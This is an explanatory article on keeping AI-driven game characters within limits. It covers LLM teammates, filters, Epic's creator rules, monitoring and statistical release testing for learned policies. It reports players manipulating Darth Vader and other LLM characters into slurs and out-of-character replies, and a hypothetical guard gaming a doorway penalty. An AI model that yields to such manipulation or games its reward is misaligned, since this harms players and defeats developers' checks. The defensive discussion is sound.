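KRAFTON, the company behind the shooter *PUBG: BATTLEGROUNDS*, gives the language model a larger role in PUBG Ally, a teammate that fights beside one player and talks by voice. Players could try it in a public beta in the second half of June 2026.

Two of its developers explained the design in an interview with NVIDIA, the chip maker that supplied much of the software. One program transcribes the player's speech. A language model with 2 billion parameters, small enough to run on the player's graphics card, then chooses Ally's words and actions. It looks up facts by calling an observation tool, which reads the engine's data and returns a short text giving, for example, Ally's weapon, ammunition and health. A behaviour tree carries out the actions and handles movement, aiming and immediate reactions in combat without waiting for the model. NVIDIA's *PUBG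 Ally AI Teammate Beta Available Now* reports that it took extensive iteration to decide which tasks to give the model and which to give the behaviour tree.

The model never moves the crosshair, so its mistakes are mostly wrong choices of action, such as looting when the player wanted help. KRAFTON limited these mistakes further by restricting Ally to one map and one mode. It also sorted the game's items into those Ally can use, those it can only recognise and those that do not exist in that mode.

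Unlike *Fortnite*'s creators, KRAFTON trained its model. It gave a larger "teacher" model a detailed specification of the game, including what Ally cannot do, and trained the small model to reproduce the teacher's behaviour, which is a form of imitation learning. The teacher also demonstrated how to look facts up again instead of relying on earlier parts of the conversation.

Inven Global's *'AI PUBG Teammate' Raised Through Tens of Thousands of Matches* reports that the hardest technical problem with Ally, KRAFTON's AI teammate, was keeping its speech and actions consistent. A teammate that promises covering fire and then runs off to loot a house lets the player down, even though the game allows both the promise and the looting. KRAFTON rented internet cafes, where more than 1,000 players played about 40,000 matches with development versions. It had written a formula to score teammates from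 measurements of their dialogue and actions, but the testers' rankings differed significantly from its predictions, so KRAFTON had to adjust the formula's weights to match what players valued.

The MindSand Behavior Engine, from the chip maker Qualcomm, divides the work in a similar way. *Brains on the Battlefield* (AI and Games Conference, 2026), a summary of a forthcoming talk, describes the engine's use in the shooter *Starship Troopers: Extermination*. A language model turns the player's spoken order into a plan for the whole squad, with dialogue and executable actions, while the game's existing systems still handle movement.

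The division of work is sensible because ordinary code can reject or correct the model's commands, but nobody has yet published evidence of how often it has to. None of these accounts includes a failure rate, such as how often the model returned a nonsensical command or described the match wrongly. KRAFTON's research lead is due to discuss lessons from the live deployment in November 2026, according to AI and Games Conference's *From NPCs to Teammates* (2026).

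### Speech has no list

A ten-word reply drawn from a vocabulary of 5,000 words has about 10³⁷ possible forms, compared with 17 actions in *DeepCrawl*. Most of those replies are gibberish, but far too many remain for anyone to approve one by one.

A mask could still remove individual words. Language models build a reply one token (a word or part of one) at a time, and software can set a swear word's probability to zero. But an insult can consist entirely of polite words, and dangerous medical advice uses mostly the same words as good advice. Developers therefore have to constrain the meaning of the whole reply, for which they have no exact test.

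Developers usually start constraining a character that runs on a language model by writing instructions for it. Epic Games' *Developing Personas Overview in Unreal Editor for Fortnite* advises creators to keep descriptions short and specific, repeat essential details and include sample dialogue. If a restaurant cashier starts talking about cooking, the creator can add a line saying that the character only works the till and another saying who works in the kitchen. Like a reward penalty, an instruction makes unwanted replies less likely without ruling them out. An instruction may also have no effect. Epic Games' *v41.20 Known Issues and Pre-Release Updates* mentions a fault in which the model did not use a creator's updates to the facts it had been given.

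A filter is separate software that checks the player's words, the model's reply or both. The game platform Roblox moderates both when creators use its own text generator, and its *Generative AI* says that Roblox does not show users any content it identifies as a violation. Creators who connect an outside model are responsible for what that model produces. Roblox's *Introducing Text Generation API* says that Roblox at first restricted the generator to games rated for more mature players.

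Filters slow a conversation down because the software has to check each sentence before the character speaks it, which is awkward in a fast game. KRAFTON rejected models that ran on remote servers because their replies often took too long for players in a squad.

Software can also rewrite a bad reply so that the character still has something to say. Studio Atelico says its AI Engine, a toolkit for game developers, does this. Creative Bloq points out that the claim still needs testing in real games. Rewriting could change what a reply means. If a guard swears while warning a player that the drawbridge is about to open, a careless rewrite might remove the warning along with the swearing.

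The filter and the command list also have to work together. Suppose the model returns an insult and a command to open the gate. If the engine executes the command before the filter blocks the insult, the gate opens but the guard says nothing. The game should hold the command until the filter has checked the reply, then either deliver the reply and execute the command or do neither.

### What Darth Vader said

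Players could talk to Epic's Darth Vader during a match, and he answered in an artificial version of the late actor James Earl Jones's voice. They quickly got round his limits. In one clip that Kotaku described, Vader swore while telling off a streamer for vulgarity, breaking the rule while staying in character. PinkNews' *Fortnite issues fix after players make AI-powered Darth Vader use homophobic slurs* (2025) describes other clips in which he made offensive remarks about LGBTQ+ people.

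Epic told a Kotaku reporter that it had released a hotfix, a small update to the running game, within 30 minutes of the swearing, and that this shouldn't happen again. GamesRadar+'s *Fortnite adds a generative AI Darth Vader* quotes the statement. On 16 May, Epic posted that it had fixed another offensive reply. Epic didn't explain in either statement what it had changed. The second statement dealt with a single reply, which suggests that Epic was fixing problems one at a time as players found them.

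Thirty minutes is much less time than EA needs to retrain its goalkeeper, because a developer can change an instruction or filter without training. But the clips were already spreading on social media by then, and a hotfix could not remove them.

Epic had other safeguards from the start. Disney, which owns *Star Wars*, said that children under 13, or under their country's digital age of consent if that is higher, would need a parent's permission to talk to Vader. PC Gamer's *Fortnite added an AI-powered Darth Vader* notes that players could report him for inappropriate chat. The permission rule reduces the number of children who hear a bad reply, but neither measure prevents one.

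### When players try to break the character

Many players enjoy making a talking character misbehave, whereas few try to make a racing opponent drive badly. PC Gamer's *Wuxia MMO Where Winds Meet is full of AI chatbot NPCs* reported around 190,000 people playing the game at once on the PC game store Steam. With that many players, somebody will find a weakness within hours.

Reviewers had little chance of finding the problem before release. Wccftech's *Where Winds Meet AI Chatbot NPCs Are Unironically The Game’s Best Feature* (2025) says that its reviewer could only get the characters to repeat set lines before release, but that they replied to all sorts of remarks once the game was live. One player persuaded a character that he had fathered a child, demanded child support and then told him that the child had died. PC Gamer had not yet seen anything as bad as the Vader case. The damage was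 mainly to the story and to quests that players could finish without earning the reward.

In August 2026, the Japanese company SpiralAI faced the same problem with *RyzaChat*, a mobile game in which players talk to Ryza, the heroine of the *Atelier Ryza* series. *Atelier Ryza AI Chat RPG devs issue warning against players* (Zotomayor, 2026) summarises the company's statement. SpiralAI confirmed that some players had worded their messages to force replies that the game would normally restrict, including explicit, harmful and out-of-character ones. It said this broke the terms of service, asked players to reread them and planned to act with the relevant authorities in serious cases. It also complained that players had extracted voice clips and other files from the game.

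Epic changed its character, while the measures SpiralAI announced were aimed at its players. Terms of service can discourage people from publishing what a character tells them, but they work only after the character has said it. They can also be unfair to someone who gets an offensive reply to an innocent question. Roblox addresses this by promising not to penalise users for a bad output if their input broke no rule.

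The effect of an offensive reply also depends on who hears it. Ryza's replies appear on one player's phone. In *Fortnite*, players can normally hear what others say to a character and how it answers, so if one player provokes it into using a slur, the whole group can hear it.

### Epic's rules for creators

Epic said in Epic Games' *State of Unreal 2025 Highlights for Fortnite Creators* (2025) that it was using what it had learned from Vader to build a tool for creators. This became conversations, which it released for testing on 16 April 2026 together with a new rule, number 1.22. Creators' characters must follow all the existing rules for *Fortnite* islands. In addition, creators may not:

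- design a character to give medical or mental health guidance;
- create one that acts as a date, romantic partner or other intimate companion;
- try to get round Epic's safety systems, for example through the way they design a character.

The penalties go up to an account ban.

At first, nobody could publish an island that used the tool. Epic Games' *Publish Islands with LLM Conversations Starting July 30* (2026) announced that publishing would open on that date, and Epic Games' *41.30 Fortnite Ecosystem Updates and Release Notes* confirms that it did. Rule 1.22 appears unchanged since April, because Epic Games' *Fortnite Developer Rules Change Log* (2026) shows no later change to it, although Epic says that the log omits some changes.

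These rules apply to a creator's description of a character, which Epic can inspect because it is a limited piece of text, unlike the character's unlimited replies. But a rule against designing a romantic companion doesn't stop a player from flirting with a barista character, so Epic still needs the filters it runs on top of the model.

Epic also stopped creators from editing 17 of the 36 *Fortnite* characters for which it supplies voices and personalities. This keeps anyone from making a well-known character offensive, but it also prevents harmless corrections. Epic warned creators that one locked character, Red Ruin Joni, introduced herself as "Helsie Midnight". Creators could not fix the name and had to wait for an update planned for three weeks later.

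### Monitoring conversations

Monitoring a character that talks means reading or listening to what players say to it. Recordings of these conversations may contain a player's voice, name and private troubles, and possibly other people talking in the room, whereas a recording of where a guard character stood reveals little about the player.

Epic keeps very little data from these conversations. It says it does not store players' audio, although Google's servers process it, and creators cannot record it either. If a creator's code prints a text value from the model to the log, the software blanks it out. Creators can see what share of players talked to a character and how many times, on average, those players interacted with it. They could not tell from these statistics that the character had started swearing. A creator could learn a little more by having the model label each conversation with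 a topic from a fixed list, which would let the game count topics without storing anyone's words. However, the model might choose the wrong topic, especially if a player had misled it.

Epic's system for reporting other players is a useful compromise. Epic Games' *Voice and Text Reporting in Fortnite* describes how the player's device keeps the last five minutes of voice chat and deletes anything older. Moderators receive the audio only if someone files a report. A studio could handle conversations with characters the same way, but it would learn only about the replies that players minded enough to report. Players who provoked a slur for fun would probably not report it.

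KRAFTON runs the model on the player's machine, which avoids sending speech to a server but leaves the studio with less to review. PUBG Ally raises another privacy question because it remembers personal details players have told it from one match to the next. KRAFTON relied on recruited players for its development data, and they knew they were taking part in a test. Such players are probably the best source of full transcripts, though testers in an internet cafe may behave better than anonymous players at home.

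### When the character refuses

Stricter filters also block more harmless replies. A guard must be able to threaten thieves, and a detective must be able to discuss murder, but a filter designed for ordinary chat may block both. As with alarms about unusual behaviour, even a low error rate causes problems over many replies. If a filter wrongly blocks 1% of harmless replies, a player who exchanges 50 remarks with the guard has about a 40% chance of having at least one harmless reply blocked (1 − 0.99⁵⁰).

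Players may also resent a restriction imposed after they have grown attached to a character. PC Gamer's *Judging by the GPT-4o situation, game developers will have a big problem* reports that in 2023, users of the companion app Replika were outraged when its chatbots stopped taking part in erotic roleplay, and said their partners had been "lobotomized". The article also reports that Ubisoft had to alter an experimental character that behaved too seductively. Ubisoft could do this quietly because nobody outside the company had spent months talking to the character. Developers therefore have a good reason to set strict limits before release, even if they expect to relax them later.

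A refusal does less damage if the character stays in its role. Epic Games' *Conversations* lists separate errors for messages that moderation blocked, that took too long, that were too long or that exceeded a usage limit. The guard's designers could write several lines for each error. If the filter blocks a remark, the guard might tell the player to mind their manners. If the server is slow, the guard could say that it is busy and ask the player to come back. The game needs to distinguish between these errors because blaming the player for a slow server would be annoying.

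Some refusals will still come at a bad time, and Epic has warned that it may limit how much islands can use the model. If a player needs the guard's permission to enter the city, the designers should provide another way in, such as a permit sold at the town hall.

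## Combining the methods and testing before release

The town guard needs a hard rule against attacking civilians, a constraint on leaving its district, and monitoring to detect when it gets in players' way. These methods can hide or cancel one another's effects, so the team must decide what to record before training starts.

### The guard's path to release

The team can start by running its software tests on a scripted guard. If that guard never attacks anyone but still triggers the test for attacks on civilians, the test is wrong. Finding this out before training rather than after saves a lot of work.

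| Stage | What the team does | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the rules | Runs each test on a scripted guard | Each violation the test reports, and the version of the rules |
| Hard rule | Masks attacks on civilians | The policy's scores before and after masking, and which characters counted as civilians |
| Constraint | Limits steps outside the district to 1% | The violation rate on each map, the multiplier and the main reward throughout training |
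| Monitoring | Reviews flagged episodes and a random sample | Contacts with players, time spent in doorways, and each reviewer's decision and reason |
| Release test | Runs the exact version it plans to ship | The number of episodes, their starting conditions and every violation |

These records are most useful when a character's behaviour changes. For example, if the guard leaves its district more often after an update, the team can check whether it was already close to the limit when training ended.

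### What a mask hides

If a monitor records only the actions the guard carries out, it will never show an attack on a civilian, even if the policy gives attacks a high score. If an update then breaks the mask, the attacks will start without warning. The software should therefore also record the probability each masked action would have had without the mask.

A high probability may mean only that the guard, like the masked agents in microRTS, never learned to avoid attacks, rather than that training rewarded them. The figure is mainly useful for estimating the damage a broken mask would do. A shield that replaces actions after the policy has chosen them provides better evidence, because the policy picked each blocked action. If blocked attacks become more common during training, the guard may be earning reward from the replacement action.

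Adding a reward penalty for attacks on civilians would teach the masked guard nothing, because the mask already prevents the attacks that would trigger it. A hard rule can also disable a constraint. Suppose the designers put an invisible wall around the district but keep the 1% limit. The measured violation rate is then always zero, so the multiplier falls to zero and the constraint no longer discourages the guard from walking into the wall.

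### Training with the hard rule switched on

A penalty can still affect what the policy learns if it applies to blocked attempts instead of violations. In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues compared three kinds of hard rule on two simulated tasks, balancing a pendulum and stabilising a drone. The rules masked unsafe actions, replaced them with safe ones, or changed them to the nearest safe action. All three prevented violations, and replacement performed best on average across five learning algorithms. Deducting reward each time the rule intervened improved training further.

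Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, studied this combination in simulation and on a real drone. Their safety filter works like a shield for continuous actions. It predicts where a command will lead and makes the smallest correction that keeps the drone within its limits. The penalty that worked best grew with the size of the correction:

reward = original reward − α·‖proposed action − corrected action‖²

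The designers choose the penalty's weight, α. The penalty is small for a command that would barely break a limit and grows with the size of the violation, so the policy learns how unsafe its choice was without ever breaking the limit. This would suit EA's goalkeeper, which outputs continuous numbers. The guard chooses from a list of actions, so its designers would probably deduct a fixed amount for each blocked action.

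On the real drone, a controller trained without the filter followed its path poorly once the filter was on. One trained with both the filter and the penalty flew more smoothly and stayed closer to the path. Pizarro Bejarano's team warns of chattering, in which the controller repeatedly gives commands that would break a limit and the filter repeatedly blocks them, so the drone moves back and forth. A guard with a newly added shield might do the same at the edge of the drawbridge. Developers who add a shield just before release should check for chattering.

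In theory, the penalty may be unnecessary. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that a policy trained without accounting for the filter can eventually perform as well as one trained to account for the safety limits. The filter keeps the agent in safe states while the policy learns the task. The proof does not guarantee equal performance after a fixed amount of training.

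Developers can also track training progress by counting interventions. In an experiment with a drifting car, *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025) found that the filter made large corrections early in training and fewer later. The paper illustrates this with only three episodes, but interventions are easy to count. If the count starts rising again, developers have good reason to watch some recordings.

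When a shield replaces an action, the team must also decide whether to store the proposed action or the safe one for training. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues say that algorithms that learn only from the current policy's own choices need the proposed action. Algorithms that can learn from other data may store the safe action instead. If the shield replaces the guard's attack with a salute, storing the salute keeps the attack from being credited with the salute's reward.

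Ubisoft combined a mask with penalties in *Roller Champions*, a skating game for two teams of three. The mask blocked moves that a character could not currently make, and the penalties applied to each team whenever its opponents earned a reward (Iskander, Alonso and colleagues, 2020, *Reinforcement Learning Agents for Ubisoft's Roller Champions*). Before the developers added the mask, training was unstable, and with penalties the characters eventually did nothing. The mask evidently made the penalties usable. However, these penalties were for the other team's success, so the result is only indirect evidence about penalties for misconduct.

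The Atari experiments by Saunders and colleagues come closest to combining all three methods, because they used a human overseer, a blocker and a penalty. But the Atari games were much simpler than a town full of players.

### New rules and new loopholes

Suppose reviewers find that the guard blocks shop doorways, so the designers penalise it for standing in one for more than three seconds. After retraining, it may step out after 2.9 seconds and go straight back in. The software would record no violations, but customers still couldn't enter the shop. Each rule added after a review changes which behaviour earns the most reward, so the team has to search for loopholes again.

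Sony AI's Kaushik Subramanian described such a cycle in GTPlanet's *How Sophy 2.0 is Different, and What Comes Next* (2023). Experts at Polyphony Digital tell the team which behaviour is unacceptable. The team works out which part of the reward probably caused it, removes or changes that part, and shows the experts the result.

These changes can have surprising effects. Sony AI's *From Hypothesis to Reality* (2024) describes an experiment that encouraged GT Sophy to explore different ways of controlling tyre slip. In an extreme version, GT Sophy learned to drive more slowly by drifting and turning full circles as it moved along the track.

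Monitoring also has to allow for faults that designers want. Subramanian told GTPlanet that the version released in late 2023 sometimes lost control in a turn or left the track, which made it feel more like a human opponent.

### What a clean test proves

Suppose the guard does something seriously wrong in a share p of episodes. The chance of seeing no violations in n independent episodes is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean test, set this chance to 5%:

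(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend this formula to surgeons who have had no complications with a procedure, provided n is greater than 30.

After 3,000 episodes without a violation, the guard's team can be 95% confident that the violation rate is at most 0.1%. A rate of 0.1% would still mean about 1,000 violations in a million episodes. The table shows how much testing stricter targets require if each episode lasts ten minutes and the game runs at normal speed.

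| Highest acceptable rate | Clean episodes needed | Total playing time | Time on 1,000 machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 500 hours | 30 minutes |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 5,000 hours | 5 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 50,000 hours | 2 days |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 500,000 hours | 3 weeks |

*Technical Challenges of Deploying Reinforcement Learning Agents for Game Testing* (2023) estimates that testing 601 features of the shooter *Battlefield V* by hand would take about 500,000 hours.

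If one of the 3,000 episodes contains a violation, the upper limit rises to about 0.16%. If the team then retrains the guard to fix the fault, the guard has a new policy and the team must start counting episodes again.

The bound is also misleading if the team keeps testing versions until one passes. A guard with a true violation rate of 0.1% has a 5% chance of completing 3,000 episodes without a violation. If 20 versions are all this bad, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass. The team should therefore use one set of episodes to choose a version and another to test it.

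The episodes also need to differ from one another. If the team runs 300 episodes from each of ten starting points, and the guard does much the same thing in every run from a given point, the team has carried out little more than ten tests. The software must also detect violations reliably. If it detects only half of the bad episodes, 3,000 apparently clean ones support an upper limit of 0.2% on the rate of bad episodes, rather than 0.1%.

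The guard's three rules need different tests. To test the mask, the team can replace the learned policy with a script that tries to attack a civilian at every step, and run the script in every game mode. This would test the mask far more often than the learned guard would.

The district limit is an average, so the team should measure the share of steps outside the district in each episode. Suppose 400 independent episodes have an average of 0.8% and a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The 95% upper confidence limit is then 0.8 + 1.645 × 2/√400 ≈ 0.96%, which just meets the target.

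Identifying obstruction requires human judgement, so the team can count only the episodes that people have reviewed. If they watch 300 random episodes and find no obstruction, up to 1% of all episodes may still contain it.

### Testing on a thousand consoles

Before GT Sophy became a permanent part of *Gran Turismo 7*, its developers had to check how it drove every car on every supported track. Sony AI says this could have taken Polyphony Digital hundreds of hours by hand, so the team automated the tests and ran them on more than 1,000 PlayStations in parallel. In some races, GT Sophy started last and tried to pass as many of the built-in opponents as possible. In others, it controlled all 20 cars, which were identical.

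The team discarded versions that had too many collisions per race or were too slow. From the rest, it kept every version that no other version beat on every measure, so a slightly slower but cleaner driver could be kept. The team then evaluated these versions more thoroughly, including in races with every car. Experts at Polyphony Digital also played against the trained policies. Even the best policies could not drive some cars reliably, so the team excluded those cars.

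Running tests in parallel lets a team cover many situations, but the team may still test each one only a few times. For example, 340 cars, nine tracks and nine types of tyre give 27,540 combinations. A ten-minute race with each would take 1,000 consoles less than five hours, but one clean race is very little evidence of how often that combination fails. Sony AI gives neither its cut-offs nor the number of races per version, so outsiders can't calculate a 3/n bound for GT Sophy.

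Sony AI also turned past failures into tests. After GT Sophy drove too slowly at Sarthe in the July 2021 match when rivals were far ahead, the team added a test for this on every track.

### Why live play differs from the test

The 3/n bound applies to live play only if live play resembles the test, which is unlikely with human players. According to Sony AI, human players often did things that GT Sophy had never encountered in training, and it sometimes veered off the road as a result. It could also spin out and crash when four or more cars were ahead of it, which had rarely happened in training. With a deadline approaching, the team limited the number of cars GT Sophy had to take into account. Subramanian told GTPlanet that the training races were the team's "best guess" at what GT Sophy would face.

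Players also look for weaknesses and share them. Suppose someone can make the guard attack its own allies by dropping three barrels in a certain order. If an automated tester does this once in 100,000 episodes, a test of 3,000 episodes will almost certainly miss it. But if a video of the trick spreads and players use it in 2% of episodes, it will cause 20,000 incidents in a million episodes.

Testers that search for weaknesses, such as the attackers trained against the *NHL 26* goalie, can reduce this gap. *Augmenting Automated Game Testing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) likewise recommends learned agents for finding exploits that are hard to cover with scripted tests. Developers should report these results separately, because the failure rate under deliberate attack does not estimate the rate in ordinary play.

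A limited release, like GT Sophy's in early 2023, provides better evidence about real players.

### Correcting a policy without retraining it

If testing reveals a fault shortly before release, there may be no time to retrain. In *Residual-MPPI*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) corrected GT Sophy's driving while it raced, using only its finished policy. The original GT Sophy often drove across the grass, where it could keep the car stable. The researchers wanted it to stay on the course and still be fast.

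Ten times a second, their software predicts where GT Sophy's most likely actions would take the car over the next 1.5 seconds. It then creates 500 variations of this plan by adding random noise, scores them, and combines those with high scores into a new plan. The car carries out the first action of that plan, and the software starts again. In simplified form, the score is:

score = sum over the plan of γᵗ·(r + ω·log π)

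Here r is a very large penalty for leaving the course, π is the probability that GT Sophy's policy gives to an action, and ω sets how closely the plan should follow the original policy. The log π term is essential because without it the only aim is to stay on the course, which a car could achieve by standing still. When the researchers removed the term, the car went completely off the track at the first corner.

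They tested each driver for 30 laps:

| Driver | Laps of data for the correction | Average lap time | Steps off course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original GT Sophy | None | 117.8 seconds | 93.1 |
| With planning software | About 2,000 | 123.3 seconds | 9.0 |
| With planning software, fine-tuned | About 2,100 | 122.9 seconds | 4.4 |
| Further trained policy (Residual-SAC) | Over 80,000 | 130.0 seconds | 0.9 |

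In its 2026 history of the project, Sony AI says the method needs as few as 100 laps, compared with 80,000 for Residual-SAC. This leaves out about 2,000 laps the researchers used to train the model that predicts the car's movement. The 100 laps only fine-tuned that model, after most of the improvement had already happened. Even with both counted, the method used about 38 times less data than Residual-SAC, which could not finish a lap after 2,000 laps of training.

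The planning software did not eliminate the violations, although Wang and colleagues say the remaining ones were minor. It cannot replace a hard rule because it predicts only 1.5 seconds ahead and its predictions contain errors. It also made each lap about five seconds slower. In the experiments, it ran on a separate PC with a powerful graphics card, but a released version would have to share the player's console with the game. The racing results cover only lap times and steps off the course, so a studio would still have to test how the corrected car behaved around rivals.

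### What to repeat after a patch

Even a small change to a game can increase violations. When Wang and colleagues changed the car's tyres from hard to soft, the number of steps the original GT Sophy spent off the course rose from 93 to 131. Its average lap time improved by almost a second, so a team that checked only lap times would have thought the change was harmless.

A frozen policy makes such problems easier to find, because the team can run it from the same starting points in the old and new versions of the game and compare what it does. *Leveraging LLM Agents for Automated Video Game Testing* mentions a similar method for online role-playing games, which looks for faults by comparing behaviour between versions. New content needs new tests because, as the paper notes, approaches trained for specific tasks, such as existing quests, are hard to adapt to new ones.

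| Change | What the guard's team should check again |
|---|---|
| Map | The district boundary, the shield's model, the doorways in the monitoring software, and the violation rate on that map |
| Rules or items | The civilian labels, the list of masked actions, and possible new exploits |
| Physics or movement | The shield's timing, replays of old exploits, and the full release test |
| New policy | Everything, with a new count of clean episodes |

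A patch can break a hard rule without changing the rule's code. For example, if the guard walks more slowly after an update, it may no longer have enough time to get off the drawbridge after the bell rings.

Sometimes a patch makes retraining necessary. Iskander and colleagues needed one to four days to train a new model after changes to *Roller Champions*. With a patch every week, that could leave only three days for testing. Their characters also revealed problems in the game. Skating behind another player gave such a large speed bonus that whole teams stayed together throughout the match. The designers later reduced the bonus, and a change like that also needs testing.

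### Fallback and withdrawal

A scripted fallback works well when the team knows where the learned character fails and can switch to the script before the character gets there. For example, if the learned guard behaves badly only on the market map, the team can use the scripted guard there and the learned one elsewhere.

The switch itself can cause a failure. In the July 2021 match, each GT Sophy car had one policy for driving alone and another for driving in traffic. Sony AI found that one car had switched to the traffic policy in the middle of a turn. That policy normally took a more conservative line and could not handle the car's speed and position, so the car spun off the track. The team later replaced the two policies with one. The guard's designers should switch to the script when the guard is standing somewhere safe. They should also test the script from places where the learned guard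 might need help, such as the middle of the bridge.

Players may also trigger the fallback on purpose. If the scripted guard runs more slowly than the learned one, a thief could trap himself in a room until the game switches guards, and then escape. The team should record every switch and its cause so it can spot this.

Withdrawing the learned guard everywhere is better when the team can't predict where it will fail, or when even a few more incidents would be unacceptable. Suppose a fault affects one episode in 1,000 and players complete a million episodes a day. If retraining takes four days and testing takes one, the fault will cause about 5,000 more incidents before the new version is ready. The team might accept this if the guard blocks a shop, but not if it destroys items that players spent weeks collecting.

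The team can withdraw the learned guard within minutes if every version of the game includes a scripted replacement and a server setting that activates it. Otherwise, the team has to release a patch, and the incidents will continue until players install it.
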